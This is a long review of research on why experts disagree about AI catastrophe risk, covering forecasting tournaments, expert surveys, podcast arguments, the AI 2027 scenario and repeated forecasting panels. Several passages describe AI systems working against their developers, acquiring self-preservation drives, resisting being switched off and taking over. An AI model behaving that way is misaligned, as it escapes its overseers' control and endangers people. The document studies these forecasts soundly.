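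Each group's best crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that if careful people have changed their minds by 2030, something important must have happened. Such a question therefore covers evidence that the forecaster can't yet name. But the groups trusted different people. Whether alignment researchers changed their minds had no informational value for the median skeptic. One skeptic explained that researchers who reason so differently, and who hadn't been convincing so far, wouldn't become convincing by changing sides. On average across the pairs, the question about alignment researchers would be expected to widen the disagreement more than any other.

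### Different expectations for the longer term

The two groups agreed that AI would become very capable this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. So the skeptics' low risk estimates didn't depend on AI research stalling.

The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and be at least as dominant over people as people were over other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never". Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay. They argued that the last few percent of tasks may be the important ones, as with self-driving cars. They also thought robots may lag far behind software, and an AI needs physical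 reach to control physical resources. Finally, societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median skeptic gave this outcome a 20.4% probability, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

A participant suggested a survey on a wider range of harms over a longer period. The harms included extinction, AI causing the human population to fall by half, and average well-being dropping below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The medians came much closer:

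| Period | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| All thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.) Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree more about timing than about whether AI will ever do great harm. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the version published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, covers two such studies and supports the same conclusion, although neither side changed its long-term risk estimates.

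The 30% and 40% reflect rather different fears, though. For the period to 2100, the median concerned participant gave a 12% chance of an AI intentionally causing human extinction, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%. But the skeptics gave a higher median probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to a severe fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI. Two forecasters can both give 30% even if one mainly fears a miserable dictatorship and the other fears extinction. The exact numbers in forecasts for the year 3023 are also hard to take seriously, and many participants said the same about forecasts over far shorter periods.

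The concerned and skeptical groups disagreed about how likely very fast economic growth was, but views on what it would mean for AI risk did not divide along group lines. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. If such growth occurred, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would become neither. Those who would worry less reasoned that AI this useful must be under control, while those who would worry more thought that AI this powerful would be dangerous. Within the concerned group, six would worry less and five more, so forecasters with similar overall estimates of the risk were relying on quite different scenarios.

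### Different worldviews

The last explanation is that the groups disagree about more than AI. Many skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within a few decades very unlikely. Concerned participants often started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. On that view, humans are in danger as soon as something much more intelligent appears. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations.

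These are background theories in the full sense, because they determine which history a forecaster consults before AI comes up. They would explain why two months of discussing AI changed so little. But of the four explanations, this one has the weakest evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred it from what participants wrote about AI and didn't test whether the same people reason the same way about pandemics or economic policy. A reader who commented on the institute's summary pointed out that if the concerned participants trust long arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

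Another reader offered a more charitable explanation. Nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened, so a skeptic can point to the record, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will come. The long arguments would then result from the position rather than cause it. A third reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade people chosen for their good forecasts, its supporters should take that as a strong sign that it isn't good enough.

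That reply is partly convincing, but the skeptics' track records were on short-range political questions, and the organisers had selected them because they already doubted the danger. A concerned participant could also object that someone applying the skeptics' rule that change is slow would have failed to predict the industrial revolution.

### What happened in other fields

Adversarial collaborations seldom convert a participant to the other side's view, even among scientists who can run experiments. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects and received replies from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% of the 29 described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a complicated answer, such as that each theory held under different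 conditions.

None of the scholars who replied said that the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that the other side hadn't changed its views enough. Isch and colleagues acknowledge that this could be motivated reasoning, though scholars who had done well may also have been more willing to reply. Nobody from an abandoned project replied, and the answers rely on memory because no one had recorded the scholars' beliefs beforehand. An arbiter of several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't justified it because both sides had usually exaggerated at first.

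*Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), a critical post on the Replication Index blog, argues that the few such projects haven't overcome human biases, and that the opponents often agree only that more research is necessary. That seems too harsh as a general verdict, since most of the scholars in the survey thought the joint work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. But both the post and the survey suggest that the AI forecasters' failure to converge was fairly normal.

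In a recent dispute, by contrast, the two camps became closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses after seeing experimental results. They disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a crowd, and in particular whether people do so more when those faces also belong to a minority in the viewer's own community. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how the camps used AI language models to sort out their competing claims and suggest experiments. The researchers refined the designs and preregistered two experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. People did exaggerate more when the faces belonged to a minority where they lived.

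The AI tools may not explain the result, since Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their project with a project without them. The subject of the dispute probably mattered more, because both camps could directly test the claim they disagreed about by varying the faces and the communities. The forecasters of AI risk also found a question that most of them considered relevant, but they may have to wait until the end of 2030 for the answer, and it will only show what AI systems can do. They will still have to judge whether such systems would want to harm people and whether anyone could stop them, and most of their disagreement began with those two questions.

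## Surveys and analyses of what experts argue

Whether AI systems would want to harm people, and whether anyone could stop them, are also questions in a survey of 111 AI experts by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field took the commonest objections to AI safety work from 42 interviews with AI researchers and turned them into nine statements. Participants rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for five of them:

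| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
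| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The professions hardly differed on whether AI would develop dangerous drives but differed widely on whether people could switch it off. However, every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

In Field's survey, experts who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to trust that it could be switched off and to think the risks exaggerated. Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" or "AI as an uncontrollable agent". But the same correlations would also appear if opinion ranged smoothly between the two extremes. Many experts also gave answers from both worldviews. Since 43% agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be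 concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field was working. People already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer, so the percentages are a poor guide to opinion across AI research.

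### Does knowledge raise concern?

Field also asked participants how well they knew certain ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but the results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. For scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 58% knew at most the name. Some standard ideas in machine learning were unfamiliar too. For example, 43% knew at most the name of empirical risk minimisation.

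Participants who knew the safety ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who weren't. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. This is plausible, because someone who learns why almost any goal is easier for an AI to achieve if nobody switches it off has a reason to trust an off switch less. But worry could also lead people to read the research, and a person's job or friends could encourage both.

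Part of the link probably comes from how participants were chosen. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and four of them trusted the off switch. None of the seven safety researchers could have trusted it, since their average was 1.29. If all seven were among the 26, leaving them out raises the share who trusted it from 15% to 21%, still well below 41%.

The survey included an experiment that could help separate cause from effect. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Field takes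 this as a sign that worldviews resist change. That conclusion is too strong, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of how years of study might change someone's views.

A single survey can't show whether the knowledge or the concern came first. Researchers would need to survey the same people again later to see whether those who had read more became more worried, or whether those who were already worried went on to read more. Randomly assigning people to a course on AI safety would be a better test.

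Experts can also consider a scenario without knowing the term for it. Just over half of the participants expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence". The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could state the case for danger accurately without accepting it, so unfamiliarity can't explain all skepticism.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 55% of the 671 respondents who were asked said that concerns about future AI risks were due to a large extent or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Field's results slightly support this view, since the most concerned participants knew a little less about machine learning than the others.

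### Arguments on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasons experts give in public. It covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes (2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features two- to three-hour interviews with scientists and technology executives. It breaks each argument into a conclusion and its supporting premises, then sorts the premises into five kinds.

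Two guests, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, illustrate the kinds. According to Field, LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1% and Yampolskiy at 99%. The last two columns of the table cover all the opposing arguments about existential risk. The definitional figures are the remainder after subtracting the other four.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
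|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causal | Good AI systems can counter rogue ones (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable (both) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Definitional | Permanent control of superintelligence is like a perpetual-motion machine (Yampolskiy) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

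A root disagreement is one that would remain even if the speakers settled their other disagreements. Four of the seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy depended on one root, whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two roots were whether good AI systems could make a catastrophe recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second chance.

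Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and compared every optimistic one with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker. Causal and forecast premises together made up about 39% of what the speakers said but 66% of their root disagreements. Facts about the present were the most common kind of premise but caused relatively little disagreement.

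Two AI language models, DeepSeek and Claude, each summarised the interviews and extracted the arguments, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their work and made the final decision. The three models then identified and classified the disagreements in the same way. Two doctoral students checked the extraction against 30 of the summaries. In late 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments and found that the models had missed others. After the researchers revised the method, the students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation.

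That is a good result for the extraction, but the students didn't check the step that produced the percentages of root disagreements. For that step, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed. Models that agree can still be making the same mistake, and some of the categories are hard to tell apart. For example, the method counts the disagreement about countermeasures as factual, but LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every historical fact and still disagree about whether history is relevant to superintelligence.

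The choice of categories also affects the findings. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* had four kinds of premise, with none for forecasts. It attributed the disagreement over existential risk to causal premises about whether AI systems are designed or emerge unpredictably. In the revision, a quarter of the root disagreements are about forecasts. Both versions found that moral values play little part. That could be because speakers seldom state their values, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises. But when the guests discussed AI companions, a third of the disagreements were evaluative, so the method can detect disagreements about values.

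Speakers usually gave one line of reasoning for each conclusion, and only 6% of conclusions across all topics had more than one. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, a much smaller difference than one might expect from the skeptics' complaint in 2023 that the case for danger needs too many steps. As groups, though, the two sides drew on many mechanisms, 38 on one side and 32 on the other. The pessimists' main ones were a superintelligence whose goals have no place for people and technology that outpaces oversight. Optimists often argued that there is no believable path to superintelligence soon, or that a designed machine would lack the drives that evolution gave animals.

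This fits the idea that experts choose scenarios based on a background theory. Someone who thinks AI has only the drives its designers give it has little reason to discuss an AI that seeks power for itself. But the podcast can't show that the theory came first, since a guest may settle on a conclusion and then look for a theory to support it. The host also chose the guests, many of whom had public positions to defend.

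### How wording changes the estimates

AI Impacts has collected probabilities from far more researchers than any podcast could interview. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The organisers randomly gave people different questions about the worst outcomes:

| Outcome | Share giving it at least 10% |
|---|---|
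| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 51% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 41% |
| The long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second row should not be higher than the first. The four-point difference could be due to chance, but the median was also higher, at 10% instead of 5%. Support theory predicts this mistake when a question names a particular way an outcome could happen.

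The last row comes from a question in which people divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave the extremely bad outcome 9% on average, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes an average of 16.2% for the question in the first row. The five-outcome average was lower even though people had to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which should have made the danger greater. Naming four other outcomes probably reminded people of ways things could turn out well.

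Questions about timing show even larger effects. In 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance to machines being able to take over all occupations until 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of this 69-year gap is hard to defend. On the question about tasks, people who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

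AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, 1,489 people answered one of the three extinction questions. About half gave less than 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%. The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer in round numbers, and 47% had already given at least 10% in 2023, so the median could double once about another 3% of respondents gave at least 10%.

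About one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2024 survey replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because AI Impacts draws names from conferences where those companies now publish less. Sarma and colleagues add that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One puts the chance of extinction at about half and another at no less than 10%. These interviews don't fill the gap left by the surveys, because the interviewers found people through their own contacts, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

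Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea of extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the lead researcher replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The average was lower when respondents were given five outcomes and extinction was only an example of one, which gives the objection some support. But the median for that outcome was still 5%, so the direct question can't be the only reason researchers take the danger seriously.

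### Lists of worries

AI Impacts also asked 1,345 people in 2023 how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79%. The two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals received those ratings from 46% and 43%. Someone can think that such a system has a 10% chance of ending civilisation and still worry more about fake videos because they already exist.

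Participants could add their own scenario under "other", but only 115 did. The rest may have thought the list was complete or wanted to finish the survey, but the result resembles that of the car mechanics who underestimated "all other problems". The AI Impacts list omitted competition between AI developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports MIT's survey of 272 experts, participants put that risk among the five, out of 24 supplied by the organisers, likely to do the most severe harm by 2030. Field's nine statements also left things out, and some participants used the comment boxes to say that they feared unethical companies, or slow damage to society from inequality and fake news, more than a rogue machine.

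People mention extinction much less often when they aren't given a list. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% answered an open question by naming existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a person can have only one main concern, but it suggests that many researchers who give extinction a 5% or 10% chance when asked wouldn't have raised the subject themselves.

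### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Two long texts from April 2025 show how differently experts can imagine the future when they aren't given a list of scenarios. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, Scott Alexander and three co-authors describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. Its systems surpass the best human programmers by March 2027 and the best human AI researchers by September. A Chinese rival steals one of the models and follows close behind. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their newest system is working against them, and from there the story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing because it fears China, and by 2030 the AI systems have killed almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives, but a small committee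 holds enormous power.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who object to governments relying on extinction probabilities, distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. The last step can take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other institutions to adopt AI at a similar pace. They also expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

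| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios it develops | Automated AI research leads to a takeover; a slowdown prevents the takeover but concentrates power; the United States and China race | Institutions adopt AI slowly and keep control; accidents and misuse cause damage that society can contain; inequality grows and trust declines |
| Scenarios it leaves out or barely develops | AI research stalls; institutions hold back the technology for decades; many ordinary systems cause a disaster together | AI automates its own research within months; one company secretly pulls far ahead; a takeover happens step by step |

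Each theory makes the other text's scenarios seem unimportant. If AI can do AI research, the decisive events happen inside one company within a few months, and it hardly matters how slowly hospitals buy software. If real-world use determines how fast AI changes society, a breakthrough inside a company only starts a long process that gives people time to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss an AI takeover, but they consider it speculative and prefer policies that would help society withstand many kinds of harm.

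AI researchers are divided about the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027*. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median participant thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress once AI does most research, is broadly correct. But the median participant gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of first outperforming them at every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The comparison with *AI 2027* is loose because its explosion starts with programming, before machines can do everything. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, also reports disagreement over whether AI can keep improving itself and how soon.

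Both texts contain claims that later evidence could weaken. Kokotajlo and his colleagues based their dates partly on the growing length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, so a slowdown in that growth would push the dates back. They have since revised the dates. They never claimed to be certain about 2027, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly did much better at either, their case that human abilities are hard to surpass would be weaker. Rapid adoption in hospitals and courts, with little human supervision, would weaken their case about institutions.

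*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, lists points on which both sides agree. They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI far more general and capable than today's, but that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. They also agree that strong AGI may not arrive this decade, that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

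This is closer to a useful crux than anything the concerned and skeptical groups found in 2023, because the two teams agree to some extent about what an event would mean but disagree about how likely it is to happen soon. It would not settle everything, since a technology can be abnormal without being catastrophic, and the teams could still argue about whether people would keep control of it or whether a particular system counts as strong AGI.

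The joint statement also shows how little a published scenario reveals about what its authors considered. A reader of *AI 2027* alone might think its authors had overlooked slow progress, but they accept that strong AGI may not arrive this decade. Koçak and colleagues face the same limit and make no claim about the podcast guests' private reasoning. AI Impacts and Field also did not record which scenarios people had gone through before answering. A researcher who gave extinction a 1% chance may have studied takeover scenarios for years, or may have first thought about them on reading the question.

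## Repeated forecasts and public track records

Surveying each expert once can't show whether they learn from events, so researchers need forecasts from the same people before and after new results come in. They also have to separate forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability from forecasts of how probable a catastrophe is, because a forecaster can be wrong by years about the timing and still have no reason to change their estimate of the probability.

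### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Every month or so it sends the panel a new set of questions, called a wave. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts replied: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The institute put the same questions to 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

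The panelists disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between panelists and about half from each panelist's own uncertainty.

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from wave 1. It asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. The averages for people who answered both times come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

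| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so turnover can't explain these changes. The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far as the experts. But 74% of all respondents stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than that. With that many people lowering their answers, some of the movement is probably noise.

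In Wave 8, the institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The institute gave no earlier forecasts for this question, so the 2050 date can be compared with later waves but doesn't show whether the panel's timelines have shortened.

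The year a panelist names for AGI is also a forecast of how other panelists will vote. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it has arrived should name a later year. The Forecasting Research Institute has had to correct a report over this kind of question before. Its first report presented predictions of the panel's votes as if they were probabilities of the events, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

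### Forecasts of AI progress that were too low

Several of the panel's shorter-range forecasts have already failed or nearly failed. The programming result below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The last two rows come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), in which Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel and co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored several groups' forecasts.

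| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Experts, late 2025: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80% of the time | Experts, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
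| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The first row is less dramatic than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. The best earlier models had solved one each, though not all the same one. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. By either figure, AI reached in weeks a score that the median expert had expected to take five years.

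Over the 18 months that Todd examined, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. This order may already be changing, since in wave 8 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

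Todd applied the same test to his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. The median researcher in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 hadn't expected this until about 2054.

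Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace didn't last. He also misread test scores. If one improvement raises a score from 2% to 4%, another of the same size may raise a score from 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting something nearer 12%. He says that he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. These explanations are better than saying that AI is unpredictable, because a forecaster can use them to change later forecasts.

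Todd had argued publicly since March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, so his conclusion that others underestimated the pace of progress supports his own earlier view. His scoring also depends heavily on test results and revenue. Most forecasters, including him, had expected no large effect on national income or employment by now, and they were right.

### Whether the risk estimates followed

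In wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the chance that AI directly causes a global catastrophe, which again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' overall medians appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The table also gives their medians on two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030, along with two other sets of forecasts for comparison:

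| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute published no earlier risk figures from the same panel, so nobody can yet say whether these experts became more worried as AI improved. Their medians for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those from the 2022 tournament, even though AI was beating experts' forecasts in the meantime. The medians could have fallen this far without anyone changing their mind, because the two groups of experts differ. The 2022 figures came from 30 AI specialists, and the tournament had recruited many of its experts from circles that take AI risk seriously, while LEAP's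 experts include dozens of economists.

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about both AI timelines and catastrophic risk more than once, with mostly different respondents each time. Between its last two surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved five years earlier, while the average probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by only about two percentage points.

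LEAP's conditional forecasts will allow a better test later of whether experts revise their forecasts consistently. Suppose an expert accepts the median risks for 2100, which are 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and ignore the scenarios in between. If the expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, their overall risk estimate should be 3.6%. If new results raise that chance to 40%, the estimate should rise to 5.2%, and an expert who leaves it at 3.6% should explain why.

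The four AI models in the table belong to an automated dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. The institute can ask them the same questions as often as it likes, but this group of forecasters will also change over time, because the dashboard uses whichever eligible models score highest on a general index of ability. A change in the median may therefore only mean that a new model has replaced an old one. The four already differ widely, with forecasts for 2050 from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute also asked each model to assume that AI abilities six months later would be at the upper quartile of its own prediction, and the typical forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

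### A biological capability that arrived early

The clearest case of a dangerous ability arriving sooner than forecast concerns biology. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that an AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong.

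Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

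Someone who held both median views, a risk of 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the ability, can have given the ability at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. The o3 result must therefore have surprised them, and to be consistent they would have to raise their forecast to 1.5% or explain why not.

There were respectable reasons for an expert not to raise their estimate. The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added danger. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% in a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, but 0.4% if companies also stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An expert could also have decided that the test was easier than it had seemed, or that a model's answers to questions about laboratory work are a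 poor guide to how well it can help someone do that work. But the study collected only one round of forecasts, so it can't show which of the 68 participants raised their estimates, or why the others didn't.

The institute did question people twice in a separate study, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Another organisation, Active Site, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices in each group would complete all three main tasks:

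| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave their estimates again, knowing that AI had made no detectable difference. Twenty-six lowered their forecast for an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

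The change is about as large as their other answers would suggest. The same forecasters said that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, the risk would roughly double. They had expected AI to make novices about twice as successful, so learning that it hadn't helped at all should lower their estimate of the risk by less than half. The forecasters' estimates also became more alike, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some may have moved toward the group.

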